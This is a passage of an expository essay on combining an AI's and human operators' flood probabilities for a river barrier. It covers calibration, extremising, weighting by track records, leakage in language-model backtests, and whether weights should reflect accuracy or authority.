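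Calibrating the sources before pooling them is not enough, though. If they still differ, their linear pool is underconfident, by Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem. The last row of the table accounts for the evidence the sources don't share, and doing so reverses tonight's decision.

Recalibrating only the sources can make the pool's calibration worse. In the earlier example, two calibrated sources each gave 0.30 or 0.70. If both start to exaggerate and give 0.155 or 0.845 instead, their average is 0.155, 0.50 or 0.845, and floods follow at exactly those rates, so the pool is calibrated even though both sources are overconfident. An owner who then recalibrates each source but not the pool gets the underconfident average again.

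With log-odds, all of these steps collapse into one formula:

pooled log-odds = b + c₁ × AI's log-odds + c₂ × operators' log-odds.

In the table's last row, b is 0, c₁ is 0.375 and c₂ is 1.5. The owner can fit all three numbers together by logistic regression, without deciding which part of c₁ is a weight and which part is a correction. The learned log-odds pool of Peng and colleagues has this form without the intercept. Allard and colleagues prove that if a calibrated pool of this kind exists, maximum likelihood will find it given enough data.

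The resulting pool is no longer externally Bayesian, because its coefficients don't sum to one. Here they sum to 1.875, so a gauge reading that both parties have seen divides the odds by about 13 when it should divide them by 4. As with the linear pool, it is safer to pool before such a reading arrives.

Some evidence about order comes from human forecasters. Baron and colleagues report that Turner and others compared several methods in 2013, and that extremising each forecast before averaging did worse than both averaging first and averaging log-odds. One likely cause is that extremising first also exaggerates forecasts on the wrong side of 0.50. With forecasts of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20 and a factor of 2, extremising first gives 0.65 and averaging first gives 0.69. But those experiments applied the same correction to everybody, so they have little bearing on a barrier where the two sources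 need opposite corrections.

Separate corrections also let the owner fit the AI's correction on nights when no operator gave a number, and refit it without changing the operators' correction.

### Language models as forecasters

Alur and colleagues (2025) found that language models hedge. A model may give a probability of 0.60 to an event that deserves 0.85. The researchers think this probably comes from training on human ratings of the models' answers. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that a swimming world record would survive for another month. It put the record's chance of surviving any ordinary week at better than 99%, then lowered its answer for the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. This example is weak evidence of excessive hedging, because the month included the Paris Olympics.

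Their measurements are more persuasive. They corrected forecasts on some ForecastBench questions in several ways. The fixed factor was √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. The table gives Brier scores. The uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted to the same question set | Fitted to a different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the average probability | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
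| Extremising the average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The fixed factor lowered the Brier score by about 6%. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. The correction changes forecasts near 0.50 very little, and the score can't fall much for forecasts near 0 or 1.

It isn't clear how much of this is hedging, because the corrected forecasts were averages over several runs of the model, and such an average can need extremising even if every run is calibrated. Alur and colleagues found that the best factor was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecaster figure is also for a pooled forecast, the median on each question. We can't infer from either factor how to adjust a single report from one AI or one operator.

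Peng and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in 70 language-model forecasters and in pools of them. They sorted forecasts into ten equal bins, took the gap in each bin between the mean forecast and the frequency of the event, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The pairs of weaker models that matched or beat a stronger one were generally well calibrated. In a control experiment, recalibrating single models could not generally explain the pairs' gains, so pooling added something beyond recalibration.

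Average calibration error can make a flood forecaster look better than it is. Suppose an AI gives a well-calibrated flood probability of 0.01 on 990 nights and a probability of 0.95 on ten others, only five of which bring a flood. Its average calibration error is just 0.0045, but it is badly overconfident on the ten nights when the barrier might close. The owner should check the high forecasts separately.

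### Few floods and new software

A correction fitted to a short record can be worse than no correction. Suppose the pooled probability was 0.70 on each of 50 past nights and the true factor is 1.5. The standard error of the fitted factor is about 0.4, so the fitted factor could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, which would turn 0.70 into anything from 0.64 to 0.88. Halving the error would take 200 such nights. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, another forum post, cites this freedom to choose the factor as a reason to be sceptical of extremising in general.

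Alur and colleagues used √3 instead of their own fitted value to avoid overfitting, and lost very little by doing so. An owner could start from a fixed factor and adjust it slowly as the record grows. Allard and colleagues compare models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. With 50 nights, each added parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2 for the criterion to favour including it. Isotonic regression overfits most easily because it can put a step almost anywhere.

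Rare events make the problem worse, because nearly all the data are at the low end of the scale. If no flood followed any of the 300 lowest forecasts, isotonic regression assigns them a probability of zero, and a geometric pool would then return zero whatever the other forecasts are. But 300 nights without a flood are compatible with a flood rate of nearly 1%. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

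Platt scaling avoids zeros by assuming that one straight line fits the whole scale, so data from quiet nights largely determine how it adjusts a report of 0.95. Extremising can also cause errors at low probabilities. A factor of √3 turns 0.02 into 0.001. If calling in a pump crew costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of 10, the threshold for calling is 0.01, so the correction changes the decision from calling the crew to not calling it. Asking both sources about a lower water mark that the river passes several times a year would provide more outcomes for fitting the correction. This assumes that they misjudge high water in the same way as moderate water, which an engineer may doubt.

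An update to the AI can make its correction obsolete. If the old version needed its log-odds halved and the new one is calibrated, the old correction wrongly lowers a 0.95 to 0.813. The last column of scores above gives a rough idea of how much a mismatched correction affects scores, although the mismatch there came from changing the questions, not the model. Platt scaling fitted to a different question set still beat no correction, but it did worse than the fixed factor. The differences are small and come from one set of questions.

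The owner could test the new version on past nights before switching over, but this is risky with a language model, which may have learned from its training data which nights flooded. Alur and colleagues found that live web pages also revealed later events in searches restricted to earlier dates. Until the new version has its own record, a mild fixed correction factor seems safer than the correction used for the old version.

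### Changing what the operators said

Operators may reasonably object when the software turns their 0.60 into 0.69, because they chose the number and may have to answer for it at an inquiry. They may also hear the correction as an accusation of timidity. Baron and colleagues' account gives them a partial defence. Someone who says 0.60 because they know they lack information may be perfectly calibrated, with no bias to correct. In that case the pool needs correcting, because it draws on more information than any one member has. An owner can then leave the operators' number alone and extremise the pooled result.

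Where the record shows that the operators' own reports are too cautious, the correction is based on how often events they gave a probability of 0.60 have happened. The log should keep their original 0.60 alongside the corrected figure and the past nights that support the correction. It should treat the AI's 0.95 the same way.

The objection has more force if the purpose of pooling is compromise, because extremising two reports of 0.70 to 0.845 overrules both parties. An owner who wants accuracy can defend that, but only if the operators agreed to the rule beforehand. It is harder to answer the operators' statistical objection that a correction based on everyone who has worked the night shift may not fit tonight's operator, who may be new or may be the only one on the team who never hedges.

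## Weights from track records of unequal length

Recalibrating a source requires only its own record, but weighting two sources requires comparing their records, which often differ greatly in length. An AI can produce forecasts for thousands of past nights in an afternoon, while its operators may have written down a probability on only forty.

Forecasting research has the same imbalance. In ForecastBench, language models answer 1,000 questions within 24 hours, while the public and superforecasters answer 200 of them in surveys that take ten days (ForecastBench slides, 2025). The human survey leaves out questions that combine two events because expert forecasters are expensive (*ForecastBench*, 2024). According to *The copier line*, a forum post, the superforecasters' record has 57 resolved market questions and 521 questions built from data series, while the 572 entries the post counts have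 about 740 resolved market forecasts each.

Luck affects a short record much more than a long one. For this reason, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance over many questions. Suppose a calibrated source always reports 0.30 or 0.70, so its expected Brier score is 0.210. Its average score over forty nights has a standard error of 0.029, so it could easily score 0.18 or 0.24. Over 2,000 nights, the standard error is 0.004.

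### What each record hides

A long record is less useful if the AI learned from its training data which nights flooded. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may contain information about events after its stated training cutoff, so it is safer to count only the nights after its release date.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the test only includes questions that already have answers and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and Goel's team found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set had this problem, and at least 10% in another.

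A common check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable, because a model's legitimate knowledge is also fresher near its cutoff. When they tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, four still showed the pattern that people take for leakage. To measure leakage, they look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. They used these methods on five models that had looked suspicious and found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs. An owner therefore shouldn't assume that every good score on past nights comes from memory.

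But even slight leakage can greatly improve an AI's score. Suppose an AI would have given a past flood a probability of 0.60 without leakage, and a faint memory of the flood moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.80. Its squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the reduction it would get from knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie also point out that leakage helps most on outcomes that surprised people, and those are the nights on which an AI would seem to add most to its operators' judgement.

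Forecasting live avoids the problem but takes time, and each new version of the AI needs a new track record. Forecasting Research's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) explains that ForecastBench waits 50 days before listing a new model, because a reliable estimate needs about that many days of predictions. Software can speed this up by writing many new questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses an AI agent to screen them, with instructions to reject questions like whether a coin will land heads, because research can't improve the forecast. But a barrier produces only one flood outcome a night, however many questions the software writes about other things.

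The operators' record has a different flaw, because people choose when to forecast. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017) that the usual scores ignore this choice, and they study whether good and bad forecasters choose differently. The choice can change who scores better. On questions where the human crowd's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, the system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) had a Brier score of 0.238, against the crowd's 0.240 (lower is better). When the system forecast every question but only at early dates, it scored 0.185 and the crowd scored 0.161.

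Suppose the barrier's operators give a probability only on forty stormy nights, and their average score is 0.18. The AI averages 0.20 on those nights and 0.01 on 1,960 calm ones, so its overall average is 0.014. The AI looks 13 times as accurate as the operators, although they did better on the stormy nights, the only ones that both forecast. Filling in the operators' missing forecasts with 0.50 would make the comparison even less fair, because it would add a score of 0.25 to their record for each calm night.

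Researchers sometimes adjust scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench has to do this because its superforecasters answered one fixed set in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer different questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the point is sound. The barrier's owner can avoid the adjustment by comparing the AI and the operators only on nights when both gave a probability. The AI's other 1,960 nights can still help recalibrate it, but they give no direct evidence of how much the operators add.

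### The best weight for a second source

Let g be the AI's probability, f the operators' and y the outcome, which is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise. Write d = f − g for the disagreement and e = g − y for the AI's error. If the operators have weight λ in a linear pool, the pooled probability is g + λd and its error is e + λd. The pool's expected Brier score is therefore

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²],

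where E is the average over nights. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = −E[de] / E[d²].

With this weight, the pool's Brier score is lower than the AI's by

E[de]² / E[d²].

This gain is the operators' complementary value, which is the accuracy they add to the pool, not their accuracy alone. The operators should get a positive weight if their probability tends to be higher than the AI's when the AI's is too low, and lower when the AI's is too high. The formula can also give them a negative weight, as in the earlier model of correlated errors.

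The operators' own error is e + d, so their Brier score is E[e²] + 2E[de] + E[d²]. Solving this for E[de] and substituting it into the formula gives a more convenient version:

λ = 1/2 − (operators' Brier score − AI's Brier score) / (2E[d²]).

Equally accurate sources therefore get equal weights. A less accurate source should still get a positive weight if its Brier score is worse by less than the average squared disagreement. Suppose the AI scores 0.100, the operators score 0.120 and the average squared disagreement is 0.040. The operators' weight is then 0.25, and the pool scores 0.0975, better than either source. Tonight the AI reports 0.95 and the operators report 0.60, so the pool gives 0.86 and the barrier closes. If the average squared disagreement were only 0.020, the operators' weight would be zero. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting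 and Prediction* that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a pool than a stronger one that repeats information the pool already has.

The formula also shows how easily leakage can distort a weight. In the same example, suppose the AI faintly remembers every past night, which moves each forecast a tenth of the way to the outcome. Its Brier score falls from 0.100 to 0.081, a change few people would find suspicious. The average squared disagreement becomes 0.039, and the operators' best weight falls from 0.25 to zero. An owner who trusted that test would start ignoring operators who actually improve the pool.

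### A weaker source that helped

Tiwari and colleagues used this formula to study when a language model improves an existing forecast. They collected 4,974 resolved yes/no questions, with outside forecasts from two prediction markets, two sets of crowd forecasts and statistical models of five kinds of data. Four open-weight models (two gpt-oss and two Llama) forecast each question without searching the web or seeing the outside forecast.

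The pooling method, called a competence gate, works through the questions in order of date. For each question, it fits two sets of weights to earlier questions with known outcomes, one for all the outside sources together and one for the individual source. It then mixes the two sets, pools the forecasts and recalibrates the result. Until 150 outcomes are available, it returns the outside forecast.

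| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the calibrated outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated outside forecast | 0.0757 | – |
| Best single model | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Pool of the four models | 0.0873 | 15.30% worse |
| Pool with the same weights for every outside source | 0.0743 | 1.91% better |
| Competence gate | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |

The 95% confidence interval for the gate's improvement is 1.80% to 4.90%. Even models that on their own were much worse than the outside forecast improved it. More flexible methods, including one based on decision trees, scored slightly better than the gate, but no difference was statistically significant.

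The gain depended on the outside source. On the prediction market Polymarket, the gate improved the Brier score by only 0.0004, and the confidence interval included zero. On INFER, a crowd forecasting site, the gain was 0.0048. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by the number of participants or the amount of trading. The models' total weight averaged 0.202 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.029 in the quarter with the most. Perhaps large crowds already had most of the information the models could offer, but participation doesn't measure accuracy, and busy questions may differ in other ways. A control room with two operators is closer to the small crowds, although the operators may know things about the river that no public forecaster does.

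Showing the models the outside forecast improved their own Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098 but roughly halved what they could add to the pool, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An owner who judged the models by accuracy alone would have preferred the version that saw the forecast, even though it was less useful in the pool.

The models' stated confidence did not predict when they would beat the outside forecast. Given one question on which a model beat that forecast and one on which it didn't, the chance that stated confidence ranked the first higher was between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than guessing. For an estimate based on past results, the chance was 0.68. The barrier's owner should therefore set the AI's weight from its record rather than its stated confidence.

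In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025, but its confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. The test covered 947 separate events, and the researchers estimate that they needed about 1,800. The models made all their forecasts retrospectively. Each question's forecast date was at least 31 days after the model's assigned training cutoff, which reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't remove it. None of the four was a leading model, so a stronger AI might deserve much more weight.

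### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The formula for the best weight uses averages that the owner has to estimate. In the earlier example, where the operators' best weight is 0.25, a weight fitted to 40 shared nights has a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily be zero or 0.50. With 2,000 shared nights, the standard error is about 0.035.

Using the wrong weight raises the expected Brier score by E[d²] times the squared error in the weight. Equal weights differ from the best weight by 0.25, which raises the expected score by 0.0025. After forty nights, the fitted weight raises it by 0.0024 on average, so fitting is almost no improvement over equal weights.

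Complicated weights often do worse than a plain average, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and concluded that simple methods often do well against complex ones. In one competition covering 1,001 economic series, a simple average did better than the weighted combination. Clemen also reports repeated findings that ignoring correlations when estimating weights is usually better, even though the correct formula includes them.

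*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis (2009) with the explanation that estimating weights adds error, which can exceed the benefit if the best weights are nearly equal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, adds that the possible benefit is often small. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points to another cause, which is that conditions can change after the weights are fitted, as they could for the barrier if the river were dredged.

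Comparing two sets of weights on past data may not show which is better. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy generally can't distinguish estimated weights from simpler ones, because the difference in accuracy is small compared with the variation in the underlying forecasts.

Equal weights are a sensible default for sources that seem about equally good. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that they are optimal under conditions that include equal expected performance, and calls that assumption plausible when the owner is uncertain. But much of the evidence for equal weights comes from economic forecasts of similar quality. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, weighting all five sources equally would have given the four models 0.8 in total, far above the 0.03 to 0.20 that the gate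 gave them on market and crowd questions.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is a compromise between a fitted weight and a default. In the competence gate, the fitted weights for one outside source count for

n / (n + 50),

where n is the number of resolved questions from that source, and the weights fitted to all sources make up the rest. With n = 40 the fraction is 0.44, and with n = 2,000 it is 0.98. The barrier's owner could use equal weights as the default. If the fitted weight on the operators is 0.10, shrinkage changes it to 0.32 after forty shared nights and 0.11 after 2,000.

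The table gives the average cost of each method when the operators' best weight is 0.25.

| Method | Extra Brier score after 40 shared nights | Extra Brier score after 2,000 shared nights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Fitted weight | 0.0024 | 0.00005 |
| Fitted weight, shrunk towards equal weights | 0.0013 | 0.00005 |

Shrinkage roughly halves the loss of accuracy when the record is short and makes almost no difference when it is long. In this example, a constant of 50 is best if the right weight typically differs from one half by about 0.22. An owner who expects a typical difference of only 0.10 should use about 240, which relies less on the record. Tiwari and colleagues tried constants from 10 to 200, and even their best settings improved the gate's Brier score by only 0.0001.

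n should be the number of informative nights. If both sources report 0.01 on a thousand calm nights, the fraction rises to 0.95, although those nights provide almost no evidence about which source is right in a storm.

### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke's performance weights, also called the classical model, can be set without a long record of real events. An analyst asks every expert the same test questions, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For the barrier, the questions might be about the peak water level on particular past nights. Each expert answers with three levels, which they think the water had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of staying below.

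The three levels divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this one. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The weights then go into a linear pool.

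The calibration score is a statistical test, so it depends on the length of the record. Suppose the operators answer 20 questions, and two true answers fall in each outer range and eight in each middle one. Their outer ranges each contain 10% of the answers, double the target, but their calibration score is 0.62. If the AI answers 2,000 questions and its outer ranges each contain 6%, its score is 0.04. The AI is better calibrated but gets a much lower score, because a long record makes even a small flaw detectable. The owner should give both sources the same test questions, or at least the same number. Questions about future water levels are safer than questions about past nights, because an AI may remember the answers to those.

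Robert Clemen questioned in 2008 whether the method's advantage over equal weights holds on questions not used to set the weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke later set weights using some of the test questions, scored them on the rest, and found that performance weights usually did better than equal weights.

### Learning weights night by night

The owner can also start with equal weights and adjust them after every night, which computer scientists call online learning. For the linear pool, the owner can do this with Raiffa's formula, which multiplies each source's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. With two sources, the product of the pooled probabilities of what happened over all nights equals the average of the two sources' own products, which is at least half the larger one. The pool's total log score is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69, worse than the better source's, however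 many nights pass. After forty nights, that is at most about 0.017 a night.

The guarantee doesn't require the sources to be calibrated or the river to behave as it did in the past. But Raiffa's formula usually ends up giving nearly all the weight to one source, even if a fixed mixture would do better. Other methods are designed to do nearly as well as the best fixed weights the owner could have chosen in hindsight. A method's regret is how much worse it does than those weights.

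Learning weights is harder for the geometric pool. Suppose that one night the AI gives a flood a probability of one in a trillion, the operators give it 0.50, and the flood happens. With equal weights, the geometric pool's log score for that night is 13.8, compared with 0.69 for the operators. No method of learning weights could guarantee that later nights would make up such losses.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, solve this by assuming that each source is calibrated, so a flood that the AI gives a one-in-a-trillion chance really is that rare. The sources' errors can be correlated in any way. After each outcome, their method moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have improved the log score. Over T nights, expected regret grows no faster than √T log T, so average regret per night shrinks towards zero.

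A simplified version shows how a step works. On a yes/no question, the AI's weight changes by

step size × (outcome − pooled probability) × (AI's log-odds − operators' log-odds).

Tonight the geometric pool is 0.842 and the gap in log-odds is 2.54. With a step size of 0.05, the AI's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52 if a flood comes and falls to 0.39 if it doesn't. The change is larger in the second case because the pooled probability of a flood was high and the AI's was even higher.

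Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the same bound holds for sources that are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates the probability of any outcome by more than a constant factor. A hedging AI is therefore acceptable, because it gives unlikely outcomes too much probability. An overconfident AI may give them far too little, so the owner should recalibrate it first. The method must also set its weights before the night's reports arrive. Otherwise it could use weights that produce almost any number between the two reports, and someone could exploit that to steer the decision.

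Updating the AI is a problem for all these methods, because the old weights are based on the old version's record. The owner could keep the old weight as the new default and restart n at zero. If the AI is updated after every 50 shared nights, the latest version's own record will never count for more than half of its weight.

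## Accuracy or authority as the ground for weights

Setting weights from track records makes sense if a weight measures how far a source's report should move someone who wants the truth. But a weight can also mean how much say a party is entitled to, and for the barrier the two meanings can lead to opposite decisions. An owner who thinks the AI is much more accurate might give it nine tenths of the weight in a linear pool. The pooled probability of a flood is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, and the barrier closes. An owner who thinks the people in charge should have most of the say might give the nine tenths to the operators. The pooled probability is then 0.635, and the barrier stays open. A geometric pool gives 0.936 and 0.659, which lead to the same two decisions.

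The two meanings correspond to the aims of accuracy and fair compromise. Dietrich and List call these epistemic and procedural reasons for choosing a pooling rule. They think only procedural reasons can justify the linear pool, even if it gives competent members more weight.

Weights based on accuracy can be negative if the sources' errors are highly correlated, and they can sum to more than one if the sources have separate evidence. Weights based on authority can't do either, because they are shares of influence over the result. The most accurate weights also change if the operators read the AI's forecast before they answer, or if a software update makes the AI more or less accurate, but neither event changes how much influence anyone is entitled to.

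In Lehrer's proposal, members rate one another, and these ratings could reflect either accuracy or authority. In *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), he and Wagner call the ratings "weights of respect" and apply them repeatedly, as in DeGroot's model, until the group agrees. Suppose the AI gives itself 0.9 and the operators 0.1, while the operators give each party 0.5. The AI's final weight is 0.83, and the pooled probability is 0.89. The operators should consult the AI's record if respect is an estimate of competence, and might then give it more than 0.5. If respect instead means recognizing someone's right to take part, the AI has no clear reason to keep 0.9 for itself.

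### The case for accuracy weights

The argument for accuracy weights has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probability is an estimate of a fact, in this case whether a flood is coming, so it can be more or less accurate.
2. The owner should judge the barrier's decisions by their results.
3. More accurate probabilities lead to better results.
4. The owner should therefore choose the weights that make the pool most accurate.

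In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem that supports the link between accuracy and results. They define deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney. They show that this preference is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better average Brier score isn't enough to meet this condition.

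Older accounts of deference, including Haim Gaifman's from 1988, require someone who learns an expert's probabilities to adopt them. This is the full trust that Gallow's theorem concerns, and philosophers call this kind of principle Reflection.

Reflection fails if the expert might be unsure of its own expertise. Suppose the AI is only 70% confident that its probabilities are the expert ones. Anyone who assumes that they are is 100% confident of this, and so can't share all of the AI's opinions. Adam Elga and others therefore amended the principle so that someone who learns the expert's probabilities should adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that those are the expert ones.

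Dorst and colleagues show that the amended principle is too weak. In the barrier case, their counterexample would be an AI that gives a flood 0.2 whenever one is coming and 0.8 whenever one isn't. An observer who starts at 0.5 and knows this pattern can satisfy the amended principle, because both the observer and the AI would become certain of the truth if they learned which probability the AI had given. But anyone who let this AI place an even-odds bet on whether a flood is coming would always lose. The test of whether one would let the expert decide excludes this AI, and it still allows an expert to doubt itself.

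Operators can defer to an AI in this sense without giving it all the weight. The forum post *Local trust*, which is based on the same paper, describes a forecaster called Alice who gives rain a probability of 0, 25%, 75% or 100%. A listener who starts at 40% would let her decide any bet on rain, but would move only to 70% on hearing her say 75%. The listener can still trust her to decide because her forecasts of 100% are always right, so rain follows 75% of all her forecasts of 75% or more. Using Alice's probabilities is better for the listener than keeping the initial 40%, but updating on them is better still. Similarly, operators could reasonably prefer the AI's decisions to their own and still leave the barrier open when it reports 0.82, if they know that floods follow only 78% of such reports.

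The most serious objection to accuracy weights is that they can remove human control on the nights when it matters most. If the AI has nine tenths of the weight and gives a flood a probability of 0.95, the barrier closes whatever the operators think, because the linear pool would be 0.855 even if they gave a flood zero probability. The owner knows about the AI's accuracy only from past nights, and tonight's storm may be unlike any of them.

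A defender of accuracy weights can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the owner thinks there is a chance c that a fault has made the AI's report worthless tonight, in which case the operators' 0.60 is the best estimate. The probability of a flood is then 0.915(1 − c) + 0.60c, which falls below 0.8 once c exceeds about 0.37. So someone who cares only about accuracy can still side with the operators if the doubt is large enough. This reply seems right, but it leaves open who should choose c, which can't be settled by a formula.

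### Replacing one's own judgement with the AI's

Some philosophers would go further and give the AI all the weight. Linda Zagzebski has argued that the view of an epistemic authority, roughly someone in a much better position to know, should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the same view applied to machines. The main argument for it, based on track records, is that if the authority is reliably more accurate than you, mixing in your own reasons risks making the result worse.

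That is a risk, but operators who are less accurate than the AI can still improve the pool, as the formula for the best weight showed. The argument works better as advice to a tired operator tempted to second-guess the AI. It doesn't show that a rule with weights fitted in advance should ignore that operator.

Lange rejects the argument for other reasons. Users may assume that a successful AI has already considered everything they know, and an AI that gives no reasons leaves them with nothing to put in place of their own. On Lange's alternative, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four situations:

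- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

A lock-keeper's call missing from the AI's data is an example of the last of these situations. Lange suggests that the user could then ask the AI to reassess, or weigh the new reason against its answer. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell the operators how far to move from 0.95. A vague call should count for less than a clear one, and a pooling rule can make that distinction. The four situations may be more useful to the barrier's owner for identifying nights when weights fitted to past records are unreliable.

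Lange also points out that experts who always defer may lose the skill they need to notice the AI's mistakes. This gives even an owner who cares only about accuracy a reason to keep asking the operators for their probabilities. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that working through a forecast has value in itself, because it makes decision makers think about what could happen. Both benefits come from the operators making a forecast, regardless of how much weight it gets.

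### The case for authority weights

One argument for giving the operators more weight is that they answer for what the barrier does. An inquiry can question them and their employer can dismiss them, but nobody can hold the AI to account like this. They may also know things that no accuracy score reflects, such as that an upstream gauge has been faulty since spring. And they can't verify that the AI is more accurate, because they have seen too few floods. It seems to follow that their probabilities should get most of the weight.

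However, the faulty gauge and the unverified claim both bear on accuracy. Knowing about the gauge makes the operators' report more informative, and a short or doubtful record is a reason to rely less on the AI's. An owner who used accuracy weights would take both into account, and neither reason would remain if someone repaired the gauge and tested the AI through enough storms. If everyone knew that the AI was more accurate, only the operators' responsibility and accountability would still support authority weights.

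Philosophers disagree about whether accountability affects how much anyone should believe a machine. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that the standard view of epistemic authority should change to accommodate large language models. On his account, as quoted by Mizrahi, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth, which is appropriate if they are reliably related to it. Mizrahi objects in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) that models don't deserve to be treated as authorities if they are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard to its truth, or if they can't take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald has replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in his title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

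Hauswald's argument seems stronger for setting an accuracy weight. A river gauge has no regard for truth and accepts no responsibility, but its readings are still evidence. If floods follow 95% of the AI's reports of 0.95, that frequency is the same whether or not anyone can discipline the AI.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise and that high accuracy obliges people to rely on a system. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that it may be partly an expert and partly a scientific instrument. The barrier's owner doesn't need to settle whether an AI is an expert, because the formulas for accuracy weights apply equally to people and gauges.

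Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for it. This condition doesn't require the operators' probability to have more weight than the AI's. An engineer who has tested the AI could accept responsibility for its probability of 0.95, which would meet the condition whatever weights the two probabilities had.

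The strongest objection to authority weights is that the operators' responsibility for a flood doesn't make it any less likely. If 0.915 is the best estimate, leaving the barrier open has an expected cost of 9.15, while closing it costs 8. Acting on 0.635 means leaving it open, which adds 1.15 to the expected cost on a night like this. The error may also affect decisions that the operators have no right to make, such as whether the town moves patients out of a riverside hospital.

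Weights could be based on authority if the pooled number is treated as a compromise rather than a forecast. People who have to live with a decision may be entitled to a share in it even when they are wrong, as voters are. This argument works well for two towns on opposite banks of a river that share a flood barrier, but it is much less convincing for an AI and the people it acts for. If weights represent each party's right to a share in the decision, it isn't clear why the AI should have even a tenth.

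Suppose the operators have full authority over the decision. They would still want to know whether a flood is coming, and the AI's report is evidence about that. In the earlier calculation, learning that the AI had reported 0.95 raised their probability from 0.60 to 0.90, so they would close the barrier. A rule that puts nine tenths of the weight on their original 0.60 gives them less than full control and uses a probability they would no longer hold.

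### Putting authority into the decision

A natural proposal is to set the weights by accuracy and let the operators exercise their authority by choosing the pooling rule and the threshold in advance. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that groups are answerable for the opinions they voice, and that choosing a pooling rule can carry its own responsibilities. This supports giving the choice of rule to the people who will have to defend it at an inquiry.

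The operators could also set the utilities, the values that the AI assigns to possible results. Suppose they rate the harm of closing the barrier at 9.3 instead of 8, because closing it would strand several ships. The threshold for closing rises to 0.93, so the barrier stays open at a probability of 0.915. The forecast is unchanged, and how much a stranded ship matters is for people to decide.

But operators can use utilities to bring a rejected probability back in. The expected loss from leaving the barrier open is the probability of a flood times the loss from one, so lowering either number by the same proportion has the same effect on the decision. Operators who don't believe 0.915 could reduce the loss from 10 to 6.56. The expected loss would then be about 6, the same as their own 0.60 gives with the original loss. The owner can guard against this by fixing the losses before any reports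 come in and using the same figures for every decision. If the loss from a flood is 6.56 in the barrier decision, it should also be 6.56 when the town decides how much to spend on pumps.

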